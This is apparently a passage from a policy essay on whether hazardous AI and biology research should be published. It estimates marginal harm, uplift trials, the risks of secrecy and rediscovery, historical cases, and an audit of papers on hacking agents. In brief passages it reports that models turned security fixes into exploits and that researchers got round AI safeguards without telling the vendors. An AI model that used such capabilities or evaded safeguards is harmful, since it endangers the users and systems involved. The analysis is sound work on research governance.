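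Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would have to listen to private calls and would sometimes flag a genuine speaker. Detection can also become harder over time. When the Grover team removed the articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to spot until the detector had trained on many of them.

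Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would damage security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples and did not count cases, so their conclusion can't be turned into a percentage. Since then, AI models have become able to find both software flaws and weaknesses in encryption, so the same kind of research can yield some findings that defenders fix in days and others that take years to fix. An estimate should start from how long the fix will take, whatever the field.

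### Marginal harm

Marginal harm is the harm that a publication adds to what would have happened without it. Suppose that p₀ is the probability of a severe attack given everything already public, p₁ is the probability after publication, and D is the damage an attack would do. Then:

H = (p₁ − p₀) × D

The probability of misuse in the earlier example, 0.2 to 10 per cent, is this difference, p₁ − p₀. An attacker who cites the paper but would have attacked anyway adds nothing to H, unless the paper made the attack worse. If it did, the damage also rises, from D₀ to D₁, and the marginal harm is p₁D₁ − p₀D₀.

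"Already public" information now includes whatever an AI model will explain on request. This lowers the marginal harm of publishing a review of scattered methods, because a model can now do much of the gathering that used to take an attacker weeks. But models can't supply a truly new result until someone publishes it, and afterwards they can help far more people use it, which raises the marginal harm of publishing it.

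*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) proposes a similar way to measure the danger of AI models. It divides people's performance on a harmful task with the model by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. This ratio is called uplift, and an uplift of 1 means that the model makes no difference. Using a ratio makes it easy to compare different tasks.

A ratio of success rates can mislead about harm, though. A hypothetical paper that raises an attack's chance of success from 1 in a million to 5 in a million gives a fivefold uplift. Another that raises it from 10 per cent to 12 per cent gives an uplift of only 1.2, but adds 5,000 times as much probability. If people never succeed unaided, the ratio is infinite however rarely they succeed with help. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat an infinite ratio as a signal for the closest scrutiny, but it does not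 measure the size of the harm.

Publication can also lead more people to attempt attacks. A worked example for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the added harm by multiplying the number of extra attempts by their success rate and the damage from each success. AI draws inexperienced people into the most difficult kinds of intrusion, where most of them fail, so the model uses a lower success rate for these newcomers than for existing experts. The number of extra attempts is a fraction of the existing number, so an error in estimating existing attacks causes a proportional error in the added harm. The example uses baselines from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which makes the result vary tenfold even without any uncertainty about AI's effect.

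### The toxic-molecule demonstration

People arguing about dangerous AI research often cite a demonstration from 2022. Scientists took a generative model for designing drugs, which normally steers away from toxic molecules, and reversed its objective so that it steered towards them. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, including known toxic agents and new ones, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

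Nobody made the new molecules, so their toxicity was only a prediction. The demonstration also did not show that anyone could manufacture them, keep them stable or expose people to them. The known agents on the list suggest that the model was generating the right kind of molecule, but listing them adds little harm because chemists had described them long before. A group that wants a chemical weapon already has several to choose from, and its main difficulty is producing and using one.

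This case matters for publication policy mainly because the idea was so short. Anyone with a similar model could learn most of what the scientists did just by hearing that the objective could be reversed. Withholding the list of molecules would still make sense, since the list is the part that saves an attacker work, but withholding the code would protect much less. It would also be hard to warn other drug designers without revealing the idea.

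### Trials with novices

Controlled experiments in biology offer better evidence. Chan and colleagues summarise two early ones. OpenAI gave some of 100 participants access to GPT-4 and found at most a mild improvement in the accuracy of their answers about creating biological threats, too small to be statistically significant. RAND had teams plan attacks and found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI. Both experiments studied planning, so they don't show whether AI helps people carry out the laboratory work.

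Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without companies' safety classifiers. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use.

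Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, even though these figures alone suggest that AI was no help. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent to succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

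Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success, but a fivefold improvement is very unlikely. People with AI also got further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

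Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such studies should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift. That threshold seems too lenient for a publication decision. A finding that doubled the number of people able to make a dangerous virus would be serious, and this trial cannot rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

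Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) weakened the reassuring interpretation further in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct pieces, but only 12 finished, which made a lack of practical skill look like the obstacle. However, many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. The new analysis found that 29 people had both the right pieces and the right method, so as many as 41 per cent of those who could have succeeded did. These 29 may also have been more able than the other participants, in which case 41 per cent would overstate the success rate for novices in general.

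The models in the trial often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they think future trials could find a larger effect. The trial's result applies to mid-2025, so it is best treated as a low estimate today.

AI has already made a large difference on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than novices did using them. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times,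 reports that on a test of troubleshooting in virology, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models on their own 55 to 61 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how reassuring the difference between the computer and the laboratory is. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that introducing genetic material into cells does not automatically produce a virus. He said scientists must know why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it, which no textbook can teach. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The notebooks give some support to both sides. Bad advice explains many of the failures, but more than half of the people with the right pieces and the right method still failed. A further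 pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to settle the question.

None of these experiments measured the effect of publishing a paper. In each, both groups could read the scientific literature, and only one had AI. An experiment on publication would give both groups AI and only one the paper. One task in the study by Zhang and colleagues comes fairly close, because they gave the novices the published paper on which the problem was based. They expected this to shrink the advantage of having AI, since the paper supplied the key information at the start. That is a hint that the right paper can provide some of the help an AI assistant would, but everyone in the task had the paper, so its own effect remains unknown.

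The trials also cover only one step between publication and harm. They measure what people can do when paid to try in a well-stocked laboratory, but not how many people want to cause mass harm or whether those people could obtain the materials without attracting attention. Skill is one input to an estimate of harm and cannot replace the estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* makes the same argument about capability scores.

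### What expert surveys add

Researchers try to fill these gaps by surveying experts about the whole chain at once. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

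For cyberattacks and weapons made or used with AI, the average estimate was 21 per cent if governments and companies took no new precautions, and 12 per cent if they made practical, cost-effective efforts. Restricting publication would be one of many such efforts, so it would presumably account for little of the nine-point difference. Saeri and colleagues left respondents to imagine the precautions for themselves, so two experts who gave the same figure may have had different policies in mind.

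The survey's average was 21.0 per cent, with a confidence interval of 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. The interval measures how precisely the survey estimated the average, not how widely expert opinion ranged. If half the experts had answered 1 per cent and half 41 per cent, the average would still be 21, and with enough experts the interval would be narrow. An analyst who wants to represent disagreement needs the individual answers.

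Different groups of forecasters may disagree widely about the risk. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Even the top of that range is a sixtieth of the survey's 21 per cent. The comparison isn't fair, because one tournament counted only events that killed some 800 million people. Forecasting platforms gave figures closer to the survey's, within a factor of ten. Any single probability of "catastrophe" therefore depends heavily on how the term is defined.

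The $100 billion threshold equals the lowest baseline for existing harm in the cyberattack example above. An expert who thought of money could therefore give a high answer by imagining an unusually bad run of cybercrime, while one who thought of a pandemic gave a low answer to the same question.

These surveys can provide a rough ceiling on the risk added by a single paper. If the chance of a catastrophe from all AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks together is about 20 per cent over five years, one paper will rarely add more than a small part of that. We cannot tell from the surveys how small, because none of the experts estimated the difference that one publication would make, which is needed for H.

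### What withholding costs

The best evidence on the harm done by secrecy comes from the Second World War, when the US government placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders forbade the inventors to disclose their work. The government lifted nearly all of the orders at the end of the war, which let the economist Daniel Gross study their effects in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023).

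The secrecy orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view while they were in force. But Gross found that secrecy also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the hidden ones, and made it harder to bring inventions to market. Companies that had received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960, about fifteen years after the secrecy ended.

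A ban that lapses after three years sets progress back by more than three years if researchers have left the subject by then. The wartime figures are only a rough guide to the loss, though, because patents count inventions rather than measure their value to society. Those orders were also compulsory and nearly total, so a norm that lets vetted colleagues read the details should hold back less follow-up work. When a finding is hazardous, preventing some of that work is also desirable. The whole purpose of restricting a method for making viruses more contagious may be to prevent improvements to it, whereas fewer improvements to a radar set were simply a loss.

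Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking results. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) collects figures from several fields that show how often published results cannot be reproduced. When the Center for Open Science tried to repeat 193 experiments from prominent papers on cancer biology, it could reproduce only 50, and the effects were on average 85 per cent smaller than the originals. In psychology, 36 per cent of 100 studies could be reproduced. In economics, an influential paper linked high public debt to slow growth, and some governments relied on it when they cut spending. Researchers who tried to reproduce its results found missing data and calculation errors.

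Those papers were all public, so the figures measure how often published work fails, not the harm secrecy does. But they suggest that a withheld result may be wrong. If the laboratory then discourages a whole line of research because of a danger that does not exist, nobody outside can correct the mistake.

The trial with 153 novices shows how outside researchers can change the interpretation of a published result. Its advisory board, which included experts in virology and national security, weighed the ethical risks of publishing and approved publication. Within nine months, researchers at other organisations had used the participants' transcripts in work that made the danger seem greater than the trial had first suggested. If a laboratory had kept the trial to itself, its researchers might still believe that a lack of practical skill was holding most novices back.

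The same example suggests how withholding could slow safety research. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities behind closed doors and publish only terse summaries. The companies use different tasks and standards, and many of their studies have too few participants or no comparison group. As a result, outsiders can't repeat the tests or combine their results. The harm is real, but nobody has measured it in months of lost progress or in accidents that better research would have prevented, so estimates will have to rest on judgement for some time.

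Finally, a secret gives power to whoever holds it. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated an 18.0 per cent chance of a catastrophe from AI concentrating power and resources by 2030. That is close to their figure for weapons and cyberattacks, so people who cite the survey as a reason for secrecy should take the risk from concentrated power equally seriously. As with marginal harm, what matters is how much power a particular secret adds. A company that keeps a large advance in AI capability to itself could gain a great deal of power, whereas a laboratory that hides the genetic details of a dangerous virus gains almost nothing it could sell or use to govern anyone. Concern about power is therefore a strong reason to publish capability advances but a weak reason to publish recipes for attacks.

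### Writing the estimates as ranges

Evidence like this can support a low and a high estimate for both H and B, as long as the analyst writes down what would have to be true for each estimate to be right. It can't support a single number for either. The table gives such estimates and their assumptions for one hazardous finding, using invented numbers in the same units as before.

| | Low | What would justify it | High | What would justify it |
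|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added probability of severe misuse | 0.2 per cent | Capable attackers know most of it already | 10 per cent | Nothing similar is public, and AI can guide a beginner through it |
| Damage from misuse | 100 | Defenders contain the attack quickly | 10,000 | The harm spreads, and no fix exists |
| Harm H | 0.2 | Both low figures hold | 1,000 | Both high figures hold |
| Benefit lost B | 2 | Few people would build on the result | 50 | Defenders need it, and it opens a new line of research |

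The high estimate of the harm is 5,000 times the low one, while the high estimate of the benefit is 25 times the low one. This difference is reasonable. Researchers have seen what happens to ordinary papers that others can read and build on, and Gross could count the inventions that followed wartime secrecy, but nobody has a comparable record of severe attacks that began with a publication.

No study establishes how wide the range for harm should be, but the evidence suggests it should be wide. The designers of the novice trial expected 40.4 per cent of the AI group to succeed, but only 5.2 per cent did, so they were wrong by a factor of nearly eight about an experiment they controlled. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2030 differ by a factor of 60 or more, partly because definitions of catastrophe differ. The amount of damage is also uncertain, because most misuse does little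 harm and a few rare events could account for nearly all the damage. If the high estimate of H is less than 100 times the low one, the analyst is probably overconfident. For a finding that might lead to mass deaths, a factor of 1,000 or more is easier to defend. The low estimate can be zero when attackers clearly have the knowledge already.

A range can also be too wide to be useful. Anyone can imagine how a seemingly harmless paper might end civilisation, and if such stories count, every range has the same enormous upper limit. A good rule is to include an assumption only if some informed person would still defend it after hearing the objections. It also helps to note whether each figure is a measurement, an extrapolation or a guess, since readers will otherwise trust all three equally.

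It is better to compare policies across the whole range of estimated harm than at its midpoint, because the choice of midpoint can decide the policy. If publishing would cause between 0.2 and 1,000 units of harm, for example, withholding might prevent half of that but lose 10 units of benefit. The arithmetic mean of the two ends is about 500, so withholding would prevent about 250 units of harm and be the better policy. The geometric mean is about 14, so withholding would prevent only about 7 units and publishing would be better. The evidence does not favour either midpoint, and using one brings back the false precision that the range was meant to avoid.

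A crude range is sometimes enough to decide whether to publish. Suppose the harm from a paper lies between 0 and 1 and the benefit between 2 and 50. Withholding it would be a mistake even if the restriction worked perfectly, and a more precise estimate would be wasted effort. Reviewers can clear most papers this way and spend their time on the few where the ranges overlap.

Analysts should date every range and name the AI models they had in mind. The novice trial began in June 2025, and by November 2026 newer models had stopped making several of the errors that had held its participants back. If an analyst had relied on those errors to estimate how much a paper added to the probability of misuse, the estimate would have been out of date by then, even though the paper had not changed.

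## Estimating whether a restriction would hold

Deciding whether to withhold a finding requires estimating both H, the harm from publishing it, and e, the effectiveness of the restriction. If attackers stay ignorant until defenders are ready, the restriction prevents all the harm and e is 1, even if the finding comes out a week later. If the restriction only delays the attacks by a month and nobody uses the month to build a defence, e is close to zero. Effectiveness therefore depends as much on when defenders will be ready as on how well people keep the secret.

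A restriction can fail because someone who has the finding publishes it anyway, someone else discovers it, or the secrecy itself reveals it. Simple formulas give rough odds of leaks and rediscovery, and past attempts at secrecy help show where the formulas are wrong.

### One holder is enough

Suppose ten laboratories have the same hazardous finding. If nine withhold it and the tenth publishes, the restraint of the nine achieves nothing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this can happen often even when nobody is selfish. Each laboratory judges whether publishing would do more good than harm, and each judgement contains some error. The laboratory whose error most favours publishing then decides for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated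 the item's value.

If each of n holders publishes with probability p, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder of the research independently has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the restriction, the chance that at least one does is 40 per cent with 10 holders and 92 per cent with 50. To keep that chance below 10 per cent with 50 holders, each would have to be about 99.8 per cent reliable.

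The formula assumes that every holder has the same p, that holders decide independently, and that one publication releases everything. Independence is the least plausible assumption. Researchers in one field read the same arguments and share blind spots, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If their mistakes always coincided, a group of 50 holders would be no more likely to publish than a single holder. Real groups fall between these two extremes, so for a given p the formula probably overstates the danger.

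The value of p also depends on the finding. Bostrom and colleagues model each holder's judgement as the true value of publishing plus a random error that follows a bell curve. If publishing does net harm equal to one standard deviation of that error, a single holder wrongly publishes about 16 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of four holders does so is about half. If the net harm is three standard deviations, the chance that at least one holder publishes is only 6 or 7 per cent, even with 50 holders. The curse is worst for findings whose danger is moderate or hard to see, because well-meaning people mostly recognise an obvious catastrophe without help.

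Holders can reduce the risk by sharing their evidence, by each demanding a stronger case before publishing, or by voting. If five holders each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly wanting to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 23 per cent. A majority vote goes wrong only if at least three err, which happens about 0.1 per cent of the time. A review board or a law can also reduce the risk by moving the decision to one place, although national laws leave the most permissive country to decide for the rest.

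The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If any of five reviewers can veto a paper, and each independently vetoes 5 per cent of harmless papers by mistake, together they block 23 per cent of harmless papers. A laboratory that requires several colleagues to all approve every paper should therefore expect to suppress too much, and majority approval is better for most papers.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to their own advice, which *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted against them, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among officials on leaking the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that modern scientists, who win prizes for being first, are less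 deferential than their predecessors. The objection is strongest for whistleblowing. A norm on hazardous findings can allow for this by exempting evidence of wrongdoing, since the public rarely needs a working method of attack to judge a government.

### Rediscovery

Other researchers may find the same thing before defenders are ready. Suppose n groups could make the discovery, each finds it at an average rate of r times a year, and the defences take T years to build. The chance that no group finds it in that time is:

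exp(−nrT)

If any rediscovery would cause the full harm, the restriction's effectiveness is the probability that no one rediscovers the result before defenders are ready. With four groups, each with a rediscovery rate of 0.5 per year, a rediscovery happens every six months on average. The restriction is then 61 per cent effective if defenders need three months, but only 2 per cent effective if they need two years.

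The formula assumes that the groups work independently and at a steady rate, but a new AI model could give them all the missing idea in the same week. The formula also assumes that the defenders start work immediately. If nobody has told them about the finding, T has not started, and secrecy only postpones the harm.

The estimate depends heavily on what we assume happens after a rediscovery. Some groups that find the same result will also withhold it. If only one rediscovery in twenty leads to publication or misuse, the effective rate falls by a factor of twenty. The harm may also build up gradually, as it does with fraud. A restriction that fails after 18 months has then still prevented 18 months of harm, and the share prevented is (1 − exp(−nrT)) / (nrT). The table shows all three versions for the same four groups.

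| Time defenders need | Any rediscovery causes the full harm | One rediscovery in 20 causes the full harm | Harm builds steadily after any rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85 per cent | 99 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 3 months | 61 per cent | 98 per cent | 79 per cent |
| 1 year | 14 per cent | 90 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 2 years | 2 per cent | 82 per cent | 25 per cent |

The middle column shows why a norm for a whole field can succeed where one cautious laboratory would fail. The norm has this advantage only if the other groups know about it and follow it, and attackers working in private will not follow it.

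An analyst can estimate n by counting the groups with the skill, money and interest to make the discovery. The value of r is harder to estimate, and AI is probably raising it, since two laboratories' models recently found the same cryptographic weaknesses.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

Physicists tried to restrict their own research when they discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus. In *Scientists with a secret*, Spencer Weart (1976) reconstructed the attempt from letters and interviews. By early 1939, physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, it would start a chain reaction and possibly make a bomb feasible.

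Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Under his plan, authors would still send papers to journals, which would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disliked secrecy but agreed to go along with the majority. Prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support.

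Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. They had already published the discovery that fission releases neutrons, and in April 1939 they published an estimate of how many. Weart says this prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed.

Joliot's French team were as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was, but they thought a bomb was many years away, and they needed to publish first to raise money for work on nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They had read a news report suggesting that the Washington group had already announced the key result, but that group had actually seen a different, harmless effect. They called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late.

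This is the unilateralist's curse with very few holders. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment, so the high chance that each would publish (p) mattered more than the number of holders (n). p was high largely because holders expected others to publish anyway. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or another leading physicist had written to them. Someone running a norm today could lower p by having respected people invite the holders to join and by giving holders a quick way to check rumours that the secret is out.

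A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. It absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, is good for slowing neutrons in a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded him to keep it secret. Later that year German scientists measured carbon's absorption and got it wrong. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough.

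Weart says that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. His caution is fair, since nobody can know what else would have held the German project back. Fission research from the same months also shows how much r can vary within a field. Between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons. Yet the French and Germans committed themselves to deuterium, and Soviet scientists did not at first take carbon seriously. An analyst who had used one rate of rediscovery for all fission research would have been badly wrong about at least one of these findings.

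Authors can also publish a hazardous finding without recognising it. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, predicted that a reactor would produce a new element, plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper. A few weeks later two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they had not seen its connection with fission. A norm that relies on authors to report hazards in their own work would have missed this paper, even if the two physicists had been willing to comply.

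Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors and asked them to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement. It approved harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a small number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. One report on the discovery of plutonium reached the *Physical Review* in January 1941 and was published after the war. According to APS News (2024), it was among 18 letters and articles on a list that the journal's editor sent to the president of the American Physical Society, in case he wished to stop them.

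The committee shows that voluntary norms can work, but unusual circumstances helped it. France was falling as Breit wrote his letters, the community was small, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. AI researchers, by contrast, can post papers online without an editor's approval.

Scientists resumed rediscovering secret work as soon as the war ended. *Openness and secrecy* (2012) recounts that in the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania began meeting to study the government's official account of the bomb. They extended it with their own knowledge wherever they could, and within months they had compiled a volume for publication. Once the general outline was public, competent outsiders could work out some of the missing details.

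### When secrecy gives the finding away

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched the journals for recent work on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that all sides were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City. Flerov had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and had published this in an American journal in 1940. JF Ptak Science Books relays an account in which the lack of any American response to that paper was a further clue.

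It is uncertain how much the silence mattered. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, credit Soviet intelligence, which reported the British and American projects soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The silence also did not reveal that a bomb might be possible, since that had been common knowledge since 1939, as *Nuclear Fission* (1986) shows from the press of the time. But Flerov could infer from it that other governments took the possibility seriously, which is often what a sceptical official wants to know before paying for a programme.

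A narrow restriction reveals less about a secret project than a broad one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a secret project. A project would stop relevant papers appearing 90 per cent of the time, and a similar gap would occur by chance 5 per cent of the time. On seeing the gap, the observer should raise the estimate to 67 per cent. Now suppose enough harmless papers still appear that the flow only thins, which happens 30 per cent of the time with a project and 20 per cent without one. The estimate then rises only to 14 per cent. Routine delays also help conceal a project if journals apply them to harmless papers too.

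A fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. The research group Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an AI model anyone can download, could use published security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks before users received the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. For a software flaw, T should therefore run until most users have installed the fix, and the chance of discovery rises sharply once the developers publish the fix.

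### GPT-2 and its successors

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with a paper describing how it worked, but released only the smallest version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. By then the restriction had failed, because two students at Brown University had published a replica of the full model in August, about six months after the announcement.

If we estimate from this one case, the combined rate of rediscovery was about two a year, as in the example above. But OpenAI had withheld much less than a finding, because its paper explained the method and anyone who wanted a copy of the model mainly needed computing power and some skill. Connor Leahy's decision to hold back his own replica shows that rediscovery does not always lead to publication, although a restriction fails if even one group publishes.

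The restriction would have had little lasting effect even if nobody had copied the model, because defenders had no fix in development that would have made machine-written text harmless. T was therefore much longer than nine months. OpenAI might still defend the delay as practice for more dangerous systems.

Developers later kept their methods secret as well, and rivals still caught up. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model with downloadable weights, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. The o1 announcement alone had shown competitors that the approach worked and was worth investing in.

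Models with downloadable weights now catch up with OpenAI's models faster than they used to. By the measure in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, they took about 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, from its launch in March 2023 to July 2024, but only about seven months to match GPT-4o, in December 2024. OpenAI's secrecy about its methods may have slowed their developers, but we cannot tell by how much, since shortages of money and chips would have slowed them too.

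### The current lag, and its limits as evidence

Sebastian Raschka, an AI engineer, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of Raschka's work, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Most of the open-weight models Raschka tracked were two to six months behind when they came out.

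The lag is longer for skills that matter to attackers. Epoch AI estimated it at four months for general ability in May 2026 and six to seven months for cyberattacks that October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in the summer of 2026, gives a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

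These figures give a starting estimate of the rate of rediscovery. If the lag is three months, the combined rate is about four a year, and the formula gives a three-month restriction a 37 per cent chance of holding. If the lag is six and a half months, the chance is 63 per cent. But a lag in models is only a rough guide to a lag in findings, for several reasons.

A rival can match a model's score without learning how its developer achieved it, so the finding may stay secret long after the rival has caught up. Other findings may need no expensive training. An attack that fits in a paragraph could spread in a day, while a large model takes months to build. Even after a large model is released, few people may be able to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and according to a Mozilla report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*,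 it is open but most who hold it can't run it.

Competitors can also study a model by querying it, and some train their own systems on its answers, but they can't query a finding that a laboratory withholds. The lag also starts on the day a closed model is released, which may be months after its developer made the underlying discovery, and it excludes other closed laboratories that may have made the same discovery sooner.

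The measured lag also depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. When British and American government institutes tested models on building attacks against flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 per cent and the leading American models 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. An analyst should therefore use the lag on the skill closest to the finding, and the general figure only as a last resort.

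The record also suggests that the formula fits this kind of catching up poorly, because it makes rediscovery as likely in the first week as in any later one. In yaroslavvb's figures in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lags range from 2.2 to 9.8 months, so the secrets of those closed models would always have lasted a month and never a year. With a typical lag of four months, the formula gives a 78 per cent chance of lasting one month and a 5 per cent chance of lasting a year. When rivals have to build something before they can catch up, a short delay is more likely to hold than the formula implies, and a long one is less likely.

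### Whether researchers comply

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. A strong majority said institutions should review machine learning research for potential harms before publication. But agreeing with that statement didn't commit them to anything, and someone can sincerely favour review while expecting their own papers to pass. The survey also predates AI systems that could do much damage, so opinion may have changed in either direction.

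A recent audit offers evidence about behaviour. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents able to break into computer systems on their own. Anyone who obtains such an agent can point it at a victim. This is what the papers reported:

| What the authors did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Protected their own experiment, for example by isolating it | 91 per cent |
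| Acknowledged that others could misuse the work | 57 per cent |
| Released the code | 39 per cent |
| Released the code or the offensive prompts | 50 per cent |
| Gave defenders any advice | 31 per cent |
| Gave advice specific to AI attackers | 7 per cent |
| Reported a concrete countermeasure | 15 per cent |
| Withheld or limited access to the code for stated security reasons | 7 per cent |

The countermeasures include limits on access to the code, so the 15 per cent overlaps with other rows. A further 43 per cent of papers did not mention whether the code was available. Some of those authors may have held it back out of caution, but doing so without explanation does little to establish a norm. In nine of the papers, researchers got round an AI model's safeguards, and none of them reported this to the company that made the model.

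Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70 per cent acknowledged the risk of misuse, compared with 44 per cent of the others. The papers that released material also included countermeasures more often, counting general advice such as hardening a network. Some of their authors had evidently thought about the danger and decided that other researchers needed the code. They may have been right, since the papers mostly automated known attacks and only one reported a new vulnerability.

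The 39 per cent figure is closer to a baseline for a field with weak norms than to the p in the unilateralist's curse, because few of these authors were under any agreement to withhold their code and the audit could only record what the papers said. If each holder did have a 39 per cent chance of releasing, three holders would give a 77 per cent chance of release, so a norm would have to change behaviour a great deal before a restriction shared among many groups could hold.

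Six major security conferences now have ethics requirements and reserve the right to reject papers that ignore them. Most of the audited papers came before these rules. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing the harm without doing anything to prevent it. They want conferences to ask directly about code release and help for defenders, which would at least give reviewers something specific to check.

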